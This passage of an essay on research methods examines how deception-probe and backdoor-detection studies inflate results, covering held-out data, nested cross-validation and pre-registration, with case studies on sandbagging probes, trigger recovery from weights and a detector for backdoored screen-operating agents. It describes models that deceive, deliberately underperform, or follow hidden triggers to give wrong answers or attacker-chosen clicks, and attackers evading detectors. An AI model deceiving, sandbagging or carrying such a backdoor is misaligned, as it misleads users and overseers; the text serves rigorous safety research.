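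Two of the ten cover test-set tuning. *Data snooping* means training with information that would not be available in practice. It includes using the test set to choose features or settings before the final evaluation, and subtler errors such as removing outliers using statistics from the whole data set. *Biased parameter selection* is a special case in which the final settings depend on the test set. Their examples include calibrating a threshold on test data. They warn that users may be unable to find the same operating point in practice because real network traffic is so diverse. Activation clustering's threshold failed for a similar reason, since real poison rates also vary.

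Arp and colleagues consider biased parameter selection easy to fix with a separate validation set, but other kinds of snooping are harder to prevent. When researchers use the same public data set for years, their methods come to reflect shared knowledge of its test data, even if nobody tunes on those data directly. Backdoor research relies heavily on such data sets. Guo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Berta and colleagues all used CIFAR-10. Arp and colleagues recommend adding experiments on more recent data.

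They also warn against metrics that don't account for how rare attacks are. In an artificial example with one attack for every 100 harmless cases, the ROC curve looked excellent, but most alarms were false. Similarly, a detector with a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 5%, like BEAT, would raise five false alarms for each real one if there were one triggered input for every 100 harmless ones, and 500 if there were one for every 10,000.

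## Choosing settings on separate data and deciding what to hold out

Choosing settings on one set of data and reporting results on another removes the inflation that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. The split takes some planning because probe and backdoor studies often have few answers or models to divide, and because new answers, new triggers and new models each test a different claim.

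### Split first, score once

Suppose the deception team starts again with its 400 answers, half of them deceptive.

1. Split. Before training any probe, the team puts 100 answers aside as held-out data. It uses 200 of the rest for training and 100 for validation.
2. Choose. It trains a probe for each of the 96 combinations of layer and pooling rule on the 200 training answers, scores them all on the 100 validation answers, and picks the best.
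3. Freeze. It writes down the layer, pooling rule, normalisation, threshold and metric, and stops changing them. It can also register this record (see "Fixing the analysis before seeing the result").
4. Score once. It runs the frozen probe on the 100 held-out answers and reports the result, whatever it is.

The winning probe's validation score is still inflated, but its held-out score is not, because the held-out answers played no part in the choice. The held-out score is, however, less precise than a score on the original 200 test answers. With 50 held-out answers of each kind and a true AUROC of 0.70, its standard error is 0.052 rather than 0.037. The original team's score, though more precise, was too high by up to 0.08 on average.

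If a team gets a disappointing held-out score and tries another pooling rule, the held-out answers become development data, and the team needs new held-out answers for the next result. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the same rule for a "lockbox", its term for a data set that researchers open once, after freezing everything else.

Anything the analysis learns from data has to come from the development data, including the mean and variance used to rescale activations, the choice of features and the detection threshold. Choosing features on all the data is the double dipping that Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticised. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) cites work on gene data in which the same mistake brought the estimated error close to zero even when the two groups of samples did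 not differ.

Related answers also have to stay on the same side of the split. If the team asked each question twice, once with an instruction to lie and once without, the two answers share a topic and much of their wording. A probe trained on one and tested on the other may score well by recognising the question. In a medical example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people.

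### Nested cross-validation for small studies

A three-way split is wasteful when a team has only 60 answers. Cross-validation lets the team use every answer for both training and testing. The team divides the answers into, say, five equal parts called folds, trains a probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until it has tested on every fold. Each score comes from answers that the probe did not train on, so the average is a fair estimate of the probe's performance if the team fixed the settings beforehand.

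A cross-validated average is no longer a fair estimate if the team computes it for 96 specifications and reports the best one, because the same folds have then both chosen the specification and scored it. Varma and Simon measured this bias on random data. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 20 samples from each of two classes and 6,000 random numbers per sample, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier on each data set by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error. It was below 30% on 18.5% of the data sets for one classifier and on 38% for the other. A probe trained on thousands of activations from only a few dozen answers is in a similar position.

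Their remedy was nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search inside each training part. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Stone had already described the same procedure as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". With 60 answers to 60 different questions, half of them deceptive, it works like this:

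1. Divide the answers into five outer folds of 12, each with six deceptive and six honest answers.
2. Set outer fold 1 aside, which leaves 48 answers. Divide these into four inner folds of 12.
3. For each of the 96 specifications, train a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth, in all four ways. This takes 384 probes. Pick the specification with the best average.
4. Train one probe with that specification on all 48 answers and score it on outer fold 1.
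5. Do the same for the other four outer folds.

The total is 5 × (4 × 96 + 1) = 1,925 probes, which is a small job once the team has stored the activations. The results might look like this, with invented scores:

| Outer fold | Specification chosen | Best inner AUROC | AUROC on the outer fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 19, whole answer | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Layer 21, whole answer | 0.83 | 0.67 |
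| 3 | Layer 19, last token | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Layer 17, whole answer | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 5 | Layer 19, whole answer | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The team should report 0.72, the average of the last column. The average of the inner scores, 0.84, is inflated by choosing the best of 96 specifications. The 0.72 describes the whole procedure of searching the 96 specifications and training on the winner, not layer 19, which won in only three of the five folds. To get a probe to use, the team runs the same search once more on all 60 answers. No answers are left to test this probe on, so 0.72 remains the best estimate of its performance.

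Each fold needs the same balance of classes as the whole data set. Suppose the team instead holds out one answer at a time, and the probe has learned only the share of deceptive answers in its training data. For each deceptive answer, 29 of the other 59 are deceptive, so the probe gives a score of 0.49. For each honest answer, 30 of the other 59 are deceptive, so the score is 0.51. Every deceptive answer therefore scores below every honest one, and the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. According to *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), nesting does not remove this bias.

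Nested cross-validation removes the inflation, but its estimates are still noisy. On 60 answers, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, without counting the variation in which specification is selected. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) summarises experiments in which nesting removed the inflation in small studies but gave more variable estimates. The inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, which many probe studies use. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that confidence intervals from nested cross-validation covered the true error more reliably than ordinary ones, but varied a lot and were too wide for small samples.

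*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that nesting is usually unnecessary for choosing a classifier. Ordinary cross-validation inflates the winner's score but can still pick a good classifier, unless one candidate's score is especially prone to inflation. That argument doesn't cover a team that wants to publish the score. Baygin and colleagues accept that nesting adds little if the team fixed the whole analysis before looking at the data, or has a large test set that it uses once.

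Researchers often nest the search for settings but forget to nest the choice of method. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* treats the choice of method as a second source of bias, and warns against reporting only the best of the 124 classifier variants it compares. It argues that nesting this choice is probably impractical, because it takes a lot of computation and the result is hard to interpret. Computation is less of an obstacle for probes. A team that has tried a linear probe, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour rule can add all three to the list of candidates in step 3.

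### Which claim each kind of held-out data supports

In the examples so far, the held-out answers came from the same data set and model as the development answers, so they support claims only about more answers from that data set and model. A study that makes claims about other data sets or models needs to hold out some of those too.

| What is new in the held-out data | Claim for a probe | Claim for a backdoor detector |
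|---|---|---|
| Examples | It works on more answers like these | It works on more inputs to these same models |
| Data sets | It detects deception in other situations, not just this one | It works for models trained on other data |
| Trigger designs | Does not apply | It finds triggers that its developers did not tune it on |
| Training recipes | It still works after someone trains the model further | It works when the attacker uses another learning rate, poison rate or training method |
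| Models | The recipe for building the probe works on other models | The detector and its settings work on other architectures |

A probe's weights usually can't be reused on another model, because the activations have a different meaning and often a different length. Testing on a new model therefore tests the recipe for building the probe, such as "use the layer halfway through and average over the whole answer". If the team searches for the best layer again on the new model, the search becomes part of the recipe, and the team needs held-out answers from that model too.

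Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. A detector might work on a new architecture with the old triggers and fail on the old architecture with a new trigger. To claim that it works on new triggers in new models, a team needs held-out cases where both are new. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on new models of familiar kinds, a level near the top of the table.

The level at which data are held out also determines the sample size. Suppose a study tests a trigger detector on ten backdoored models with 200 triggered inputs each, and the true TPR varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average TPR is at least 0.10/√10 = 0.032, however many inputs the study uses. Treating the 2,000 inputs as independent would give about 0.007 for a TPR of 0.9. That figure is correct for new inputs to these ten models, but it greatly understates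 the uncertainty for other models.

Teams with few trigger designs can cross-validate across designs. With eight designs, the team chooses its settings on seven, scores the detector on models with the eighth, and repeats this for each design. Any inner folds used to choose the settings must also keep all models with the same design in one fold. Otherwise, as Baygin and colleagues point out for groups of records, the inner search can favour settings that recognise a group seen in training, even though the outer score is free of leakage. Here it might favour settings that recognise the seven known triggers, and the outer score would reflect how badly those settings do on the eighth.

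### Choices that need the test labels

Holding out a data set helps only if nobody uses its labels to choose a setting. Some researchers deliberately use those labels to find out how well a method could work with the best possible setting, as Natarajan and colleagues did for their "post-hoc oracle" results.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, report both an oracle figure and the figure a user without labels would get. They trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using answers from role-play scenarios and tested them on three other data sets. In two of these, the model acts as a trader who has used insider information and then has to report or confirm what it did. In the third, called sandbagging, the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks. A probe trained on all the activations had an AUROC of 0.874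 on the confirmation data, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

They suspected that the probe relied on features specific to role-play, so they looked for parts of the activations that would transfer. They computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most, and trained probes on small subsets of them. To choose a subset, their oracle starts with no components and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the AUROC on the target data set, until no component adds more than 0.001. It typically kept 8 to 15 components. They always trained the probe's weights on the role-play data, but the oracle used the target's labels to choose the components.

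Yoo and Skapars's rule for users selects components without target labels. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

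| Target data set | All activations | Components chosen without target labels | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

A user without labels would get 78% of the oracle's gain on the reports and 25% on sandbagging. A paper that gave only the last column would have reported four times the real improvement on sandbagging. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, the standard error of one AUROC on that data set is about 0.023, so the gain of 0.056 is probably real, but the estimate is imprecise. On the confirmation data, nearly every selection method did about as well as using all the activations.

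Yoo and Skapars chose the components on four fifths of the target data and scored the probe on the remaining fifth, in rotation, so noise inflates the oracle figures only slightly. Reaching those figures still requires labelled examples, and someone who has them could train a probe on them directly, which gave AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The oracle is useful because it shows that some components transfer, so a rule that finds only a quarter of the gain may be worth improving.

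The rule that uses no target labels may still depend on earlier test results. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because it had the highest AUROC across domains in an earlier study. If that study included any of their three target data sets, their choice of layer depended on labels from those data sets. They also tested only one model and one training data set.

Defenders against poisoned data have the same problem. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studies audits for poisoned training labels, which require choosing a setting k. Defenders don't know which labels are poisoned, so they can't measure which k works best. The study therefore compared three rules that choose k using only the audit's own scores against the oracle choice, the k that works best when the poisoned labels are known. On one pair of image classes, trucks relabelled as deer, the better rule lost at most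 0.0083 in performance. Elsewhere, that rule matched the oracle exactly in one condition while a second rule lost 0.0691, and in another condition the second rule did better. No rule was best everywhere. The main experiments all use k = 20, which was not the oracle choice for either pair of classes. This suggests that k was not tuned on the poison labels, since a tuned value would have matched the oracle choice.

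### Asking whether a new method helps

A comparison between methods can also depend on a choice that no user could make. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, wanted to know whether probes built on the features of sparse autoencoders are better than ordinary probes. There are many autoencoders to choose from, so a researcher could try them all on each task, keep the one with the best test score, and conclude that autoencoders win. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows":

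1. For each task, tune every ordinary probing method by its AUROC on validation data.
2. Pick the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its AUROC on the test data.
3. Add the autoencoder probes to the list of methods and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second, and average the difference over all tasks.

The result measures how much autoencoder probes help someone who already has the ordinary methods and picks sensibly among them. Across 113 tasks on the language model Gemma 2 9B, with plenty of training data, they would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks and done slightly worse on average than with the ordinary methods alone. Adding autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement with small training sets or unbalanced classes either.

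Adding another probe to choose from can lower the average AUROC of the chosen probe. Suppose the ordinary probe has a true AUROC of 0.90, the new one has 0.88, and noise in the validation data gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 0.03. The new probe will then look better about 25% of the time, and choosing it lowers the true AUROC by 0.02, for an average loss of 0.005. Choosing by test score would hide this loss, because the best of several test scores never falls when a researcher adds another method.

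They matched the selection method to the amount of training data. With more than 128 examples, they used 80% for training and 20% for validation. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation. With 4 to 12, they held out each possible pair of examples for validation and trained on the rest. With three or fewer, they had to choose by training score. Every test set had at least 100 examples, and the average was 1,945.

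The procedure requires validation data that resemble the test data. This was no longer the case when Kantamneni and colleagues flipped some of the training labels or tested on altered inputs, such as translated text, so they compared one autoencoder probe with one ordinary probe, without any selection.

They also acknowledge a small leak, having used test scores to decide which autoencoders to carry into the main experiments and how many features each probe should use. This favoured the autoencoders, so it can't explain why they didn't outperform ordinary probes. They chose layer 20 for the main experiments because the ordinary probes did best there. This may have disadvantaged the autoencoder probes, which might have done better at another layer.

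A side experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues shows how a weak baseline can create a result. Probes on autoencoder features beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could read every token and the ordinary methods still read only the last. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the ordinary methods read every token too, using validation scores to choose between reading the last token and reading them all.

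### Twenty-three trigger designs, then a frozen rule

Backdoor researchers make their own test cases, so they can create new ones after they finish tuning. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this for a method that tries to read a trigger from a model's weights without running the model.

The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities. They normally give the right answer, but when the prompt begins with a phrase like "Quartz ledger:", they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The method has four steps:

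1. Subtract the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect, where both started from the same base model.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly this difference acts on it at several places in the network.
3. Convert each measurement to a standard score, (measurement − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation come from pairs of clean models. This is necessary because any two models trained from the same base mostly amplify the same tokens.
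4. Take each token's highest score over all the places, and output the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The method succeeds only if this one token belongs to the trigger. The training data also contained decoys like "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers. Outputting a decoy's token counts as a failure. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a random guess would almost never succeed.

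Each step has settings, such as which layers to read, how to combine them and which tokens to ignore. Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs, wrote the rule down, and then tested it on designs built afterwards. The method recovered the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models.

| Base model | Held-out designs | Training runs per design | Recovered | Not held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
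| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 2 | 8 of 8 | Nothing, according to Khilar |
| GPT-2 medium | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 | The choice of layers |

This is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on the 23 development designs would have been. But the 14 models contain only six trigger designs, each trained with two or three random seeds. If the method's success depends mostly on the design, the effective sample size is closer to six than 14. With 14 independent trials, a method with a true success rate below 81% would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. With six trials, the same is true only for rates below 61%.

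One of the six is also less new than Khilar reports. Khilar describes the four designs for SmolLM2 as sharing no word with the earlier ones, but "Quartz ledger:" combines words from two development designs, "Quartz lantern:" and "Violet ledger:", and the method had already recovered the token for "ledger" in development. This probably makes little difference, since the method doesn't learn from the development triggers, but Khilar may have kept settings that suit such tokens. All the held-out designs are two ordinary words followed by a colon, as most of the development designs were, so the test supports a claim about new words in a familiar format. It doesn't cover triggers that are long sentences, strings of digits or unusual punctuation, and step 4 would miss some of these by design.

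The two designs used with GPT-2 show how held-out data can become development data. They belong to an earlier set of four, on which Khilar ran a frozen version of the method once and recovered the trigger in all 12 models. Khilar then used them in experiments with attackers who try to hide the trigger, and those experiments led to a new rule for choosing layers. This made the designs development data for that rule, though not for the rest of the method. Khilar built the four SmolLM2 designs to replace them, and the paper states which parts of the method each set can test.

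Khilar names three other limits:

- The method reads layers 0 to 8. Khilar chose this range knowing that one of the attacks left its signal at layers 6 and 8, so success against that attack is not held-out evidence.
- One table compares three rules for choosing layers, using the same models that led Khilar to pick the winning rule. The table can't also be evidence that this rule is better.
- The method can also raise an alarm without naming a trigger. Two of six clean models set off this alarm, at scores 5% and 6% above the threshold, because Khilar had trained them with a lower learning rate than the clean models used to set it. Rescaling the scores removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment.

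The rescaling was a response to those false alarms, so the later result of 0 out of 6 comes from development data. Even on six new clean models, it would be weak evidence, because a detector with a false positive rate of 39% would raise no alarms on six clean models about 5% of the time. The false alarms also show the value of holding out training recipes, because Khilar had measured the earlier false positive rate within one recipe and would not have found the problem without changing the recipe.

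Khilar also tested the method against attackers who try to evade it. It worked against some and failed completely against others, including attackers who knew exactly what it measures. Khilar says the clean test would be to run the final rule against attacks built afterwards, on the newest designs only, but has not yet done so. All the experiments used one task, one poison rate and models with at most half a billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the method works on larger models or other kinds of backdoor.

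### Does reusing a test set do much harm?

Scoring only once may seem too strict, because machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years and the field has still made progress. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested how much harm this reuse had done, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. Researchers had by then been tuning models on their test pictures for almost a decade. The study built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible, then ran old and new models on them.

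Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The better models lost less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If tuning on the old test images had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model that scored 90% on the old images scored about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 95% scored about 88%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely explanation for the drop.

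*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when models tend to get the same images right and wrong, because trying many such models is like trying a few independent ones. It also mentions two other proposed explanations. Researchers usually check only whether they have beaten the previous best model, which gives them less information about the test set than seeing every score would, and tests with many classes may be harder to overfit.

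This is little reassurance for probe and backdoor studies, mainly because their test sets are much smaller. Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set has 10,000 pictures. If a classifier is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on that set has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the best of 20 equally good classifiers with independent errors would score about 0.8 points too high. A backdoor study might test its detector on 20 models. If 20 detectors that are each right 75% of the time had independent errors, the best would get about 18 of the 20 models right, which is 16 or 17 points too high. The excess would be smaller if the detectors were similar, but even a correlation of 0.8 between their errors would leave about 8 points, ten times the ImageNet figure.

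Competitions show the same dependence on size. On the website Kaggle, participants see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, and the organisers rank them on another part at the end. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that the two scores generally move together, but with considerable variance. But even in a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants, one team that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its visible score led the public ranking and then fell to eighth in the final one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

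With few test cases, even the ranking becomes uncertain. *MS MARCO* (2021) compared systems for a search benchmark on 5,793 public queries and on 45 private ones. On the private queries, the system that led the public ranking came third or fourth on average, and its position varied much more across resamples. Small samples can also be a problem for methods designed to make test sets safe to reuse. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that one of these, a leaderboard algorithm called the Ladder, allows severe overfitting when the sample is small.

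The ImageNet result is also about rankings, and the absolute scores did fall. A detector's user relies on its stated FPR and TPR, so a good rank is not enough. In backdoor research, Berta and colleagues found that rankings don't always carry over to new data sets.

A study with tens of models should therefore treat its test models as used up after one round of choices. Replacing them doesn't take much computing power, at least for small models. Khilar built four new trigger designs after freezing the rule and trained every model in the study on a single ordinary graphics processor, so another team could do the same. If training new models is impractical, the team can divide its existing models by trigger design, use nested cross-validation, and report how many designs it had and how often it scored them.

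## Fixing the analysis before seeing the result

A held-out test removes inflation only if the team froze its settings before scoring, and readers usually have only the team's word for that. A pre-registration records when the settings were frozen. It also fixes choices that a data split leaves open. A team can leave its held-out answers untouched until scoring and still decide afterward that the TPR at a low FPR was the main result and the AUROC was secondary. Mahale avoided this in the circuit study by setting the 80% criterion in advance, and Khilar wrote down the trigger-reading rule before building new triggers to test it.

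### What to write down

The plan should be specific enough for someone outside the team to run the analysis and reach the verdict without asking the team anything. Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents therefore has fields for the exact model version and the full, verbatim text of every prompt. The following example is a plan for an imaginary detector that looks for triggers in a model's inputs.

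| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector flags inputs with new trigger designs, in models with this architecture and training recipe. |
| Primary measure | TPR for each model, averaged over models. |
| Settings | Layer 18, last token. The score is the distance from the average activations of clean inputs. Each model's detection threshold is the score that 1% of 2,000 clean inputs exceed. |
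| Earlier tries | 72 specifications (12 layers, 3 pooling rules, 2 scores) on 8 models with 8 other triggers. |
| Sample size | 20 trigger designs from a colleague who has not seen the detector. The team trains one model per design after today's date and tests each on 200 triggered and 1,000 new clean inputs. |
| Exclusions | The team replaces a model if its trigger works on fewer than 90% of triggered inputs, or if its ordinary accuracy drops by more than 2 points. It reports every replacement. |
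| Decision rule | The claim passes if the whole 95% interval for the average TPR is above 0.80 and the average FPR is at most 2%. |
| Other outcomes | Interval below 0.80: the detector does not reach the claimed level on new designs. Interval includes 0.80: inconclusive, and the team trains no more models. FPR above 2%: the threshold does not carry over, and the TPR is descriptive only. |
| Deviations | 14 March: training of model 7 crashed and restarted with the same seed. Nobody had seen a test score. |

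The exclusion rule depends on how well the backdoor works and not on the detector's score, so the team can't drop the models on which its detector fails. The sample size follows from the decision rule. If the TPR varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 20 models has a standard error of 0.022, and the interval extends about 0.047 on each side. A detector with a true average of 0.90 would almost always pass, and one with 0.85 would pass a little over half the time. To pass the second detector reliably, the team needs more models, and it can calculate how many before training any.

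The "inconclusive" outcome matters because a team whose interval runs from 0.78 to 0.88 will want to train five more models and test again. Adding data after a disappointing test was one of the four choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated in 2011.

It is harder to write down in advance what a failure would mean. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a registered test of whether a probe could recover, from a language model's activations, information about a state that the model had not chosen. The test used 293 pairs of cases from 200 families. The probe scored near chance and far below a baseline that used the text and the observed choice, so the researchers closed the hypothesis as "NOT MET". They then realised that two explanations fitted the result equally well. Either the activations didn't make the information accessible, or they did and the probe couldn't read it. The researchers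 designed a follow-up to distinguish the two and ruled out using the old test set to choose new methods. A plan can prepare for this ambiguity by including a second probe, built the same way, for a property that the activations are known to contain. If that probe fails too, the probing method is probably at fault.

With any pass mark, some results will narrowly miss. When a clear trend misses its threshold, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, reports both the failed test and the size of the trend. Its appendix lists every registered prediction with its outcome, so readers can see how many failed.

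Researchers disagree about how a deviation from the plan should affect a study's claims. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four registered studies of a language model, one recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only", so the paper gives no verdict for its fourth study, which had a deviation. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify. The first rule stops a team from excusing deviations when it is convenient, but it also gives the team a reason not to log small problems. The plan could instead list in advance the deviations that cancel the verdict, such as any change the team makes after someone has seen a test score.

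### Putting a date on it

Registries such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted store a plan with a date that the team can't change. Many machine-learning researchers instead use git, which saves dated snapshots of files. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of how language models handle signs in mathematics, used six plans, one for each of five models and an extra one for Llama. The researchers uploaded each plan, with a numeric pass mark for every confirmatory prediction, before that model's held-out run. They froze the plans over about two weeks and used lessons from the earlier models to set sensible pass marks for the later ones. This is legitimate, but it means the five models are not five independent tests of one plan.

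A git commit takes its date from the author's computer, and the author can rewrite the date later. The commit is good evidence of timing only once it is on a server that somebody else controls. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes it. Publishing a hash of the plan proves that nobody has altered the plan since, but it doesn't prove when the team wrote it or what they had seen by then.

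A public list of plans is useful too, because it can show whether a team registered ten plans and published only the one that passed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a ledger of frozen protocols with their dates and, for most of them, the start of the file's hash. The ledger has entries for a null result, an experiment the researchers never ran, and one they ran but left out of the draft.

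### A pooling rule frozen before the test

A 2026 experiment on deception probes is a small example of the whole procedure. The researcher trained probes on role-play answers and tested them on sandbagging answers, in which a model deliberately does badly. On five small models the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes tended to rank honest answers above deceptive ones. One possible cause was format, since the role-play answers were free dialogue and the sandbagging answers were structured responses to multiple-choice questions. Averaging activations over the whole answer might have made the probes sensitive to that difference.

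The follow-up had three stages:

1. Explore. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the researcher replaced each sandbagging answer with one fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the chosen option. On the Llama model, the effect of this template depended heavily on which tokens were pooled. A selection rule applied to the Llama data picked the last four tokens as the alternative to the whole answer.
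2. Freeze. The primary measure was the change in AUROC that the template caused under whole-answer pooling, minus the change it caused under four-token pooling.
3. Test. The researcher ran the frozen analysis on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a separate probe for each pooling rule. Both probes learned from 287 role-play answers, and the test used 912 sandbagging answers, each in its original form and in the template.

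| Tokens pooled | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Natarajan and colleagues found that the pooling rule explained only 0.6% of the variance in their probes' AUROC, but here it reversed the direction of an effect. Because the researcher had picked the four-token window on another model, the difference was not inflated by trying several windows on this one. However, it is not evidence that either probe works well, since both still ranked honest answers above deceptive ones with the template.

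The researcher later found a bug in the code, which had treated some training answers as new messages when they continued a reply that had already begun. Fixing this changed the difference from 0.400 to 0.395. The researcher reported the corrected figure as a separate check and left the frozen result in place.

The test was less independent than the word "held-out" suggests:

- The sandbagging answers came from the same data sets as before, and a larger model had written them. The four-token window may suit those answers in particular.
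- Llama-3.2-3B had been one of the five models in the earlier study, so the researcher already knew one of the four AUROCs, the 0.221. An AUROC that low has much more room to rise than to fall, and a template that removes most of an answer's content would tend to move it towards 0.5 anyway. The rise to 0.428 was therefore fairly predictable. The fall from 0.577 to 0.385 is more surprising, since it crossed 0.5 and ended further away from it.
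- Both Llama models belong to one family. On Gemma, the template had almost no effect under whole-answer pooling, so a test on a third family would probably have been harder to pass.
- The interval comes from resampling the 912 answers with the probes held fixed. It leaves out the variation from training the probes on other role-play answers or from wording the template differently.

The data set a question came from is also a possible confound. A score based only on that had an AUROC of 0.946, and nobody knows whether the probes use this information. The pattern did appear within each data set, but one contained only 21 deceptive answers and another only 29 honest ones.

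### A detector whose first test went wrong

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, had to deal with a more serious fault. They study agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click. The trigger is something on the screen, such as a small icon, that makes the agent click where the attacker wants. Their detector, IDEA, checks each step in four stages:

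1. It measures how far the model's activations are from the average for clean steps. If the distance is ordinary, it raises no alarm. About 95% of clean steps end here.
2. It swaps the instruction for up to four others and measures how far the activations move. On a clean step they move a lot, because the instruction decides the action.
3. It blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time, and records the largest movement. Blurring a trigger should cause a large one.
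4. It compares both movements with those of clean steps at a similar distance from the average, and raises an alarm if the first is too small or the second too large. The threshold comes from clean steps alone and aims at an FPR of 1%.

Kou and colleagues developed IDEA on five kinds of trigger. They wrote down seven alternatives to their original score, with criteria for accepting each one, and rejected them all. They also had a written rule against trying further variants after a certain point, but they set it aside, looked at the results again, and replaced the score with one of about ten new formulas. They disclose all this and treat the results on the five triggers as development evidence. On those triggers, they report an average TPR of 0.972 for IDEA, against 0.894 for the best rival.

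Their main blind evidence comes from two new backdoored models, which they scored only after freezing the new formula. The first model's trigger was a faint pattern of random noise over the whole screen. Before training, they fixed the trigger, the set of clean steps and the criteria for a working backdoor, which included an attack success rate of at least 80%. The trained model met these criteria. But when they collected the detector's inputs, they forgot to resize the screenshots as they had in training. The model followed the trigger on none of 1,000 steps, so there was nothing to detect, and they made no detection claim from that run.

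Teams tend to look for bugs more often after a bad result than after a good one, and finding a bug gives them a reason to run the experiment again. Here the fault was visible without the detector's scores, because the attack had failed completely. Kou and colleagues still wrote rules for the repeat before running it. They would change only the resizing, and would open the scores only if the attack worked at least 80% of the time on the new inputs and the model followed the trigger on at least 500 steps. They would report the outcome, whatever it was, beside the first run, and would not attempt a third.

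In the corrected run, the model followed the trigger on 989 of 1,000 steps. IDEA detected 97.5% of these and falsely flagged 0.9% of held-out clean steps. The second new model used one of the five development triggers on a different, larger agent.

| Score | TPR, new trigger | TPR, different agent |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 0.975 | 0.883 |
| Distance from the average alone (stage 1) | 0.998 | 0.301 |
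| Largest effect of blurring alone (stage 3) | 0.985 | 0.116 |
| The original score that IDEA replaced | 0.228 | 0.948 |

On the new trigger, the simple distance check did better than the full method that contains it. On the different agent, the score that Kou and colleagues had discarded did better. They point out that IDEA is the only one of the four scores that stays high on both, which is true and useful to a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect. But they had committed only to reporting all four scores on the new models and had set no criterion for success. If they had registered "the highest worst-case TPR" as the criterion, this would have been a successful prediction. Without that, it is a reasonable interpretation of results from only two models.

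### Thirty-one choices in experiments with AI agents

Probe and backdoor studies share many settings with experiments in which researchers treat language models as participants and study how they negotiate, estimate or judge. Vaccaro lists 31 degrees of freedom in these experiments, in seven groups. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the studies in earlier sections.

| Group | Examples from the taxonomy | Equivalent in a probe or backdoor study |
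|---|---|---|
| Choice of agent | Model family and version, temperature, token limit | The model that supplies the activations |
| Scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools, system message | A system message before the answer |
| Prompts | Wording, examples, order of instructions | The instruction that makes the model lie |
| Design | Tasks, items, samples per condition | Data sets, trigger designs, poison rate |
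| Processing responses | Parsing rules, refusals, retries | Which answers count as deceptive |
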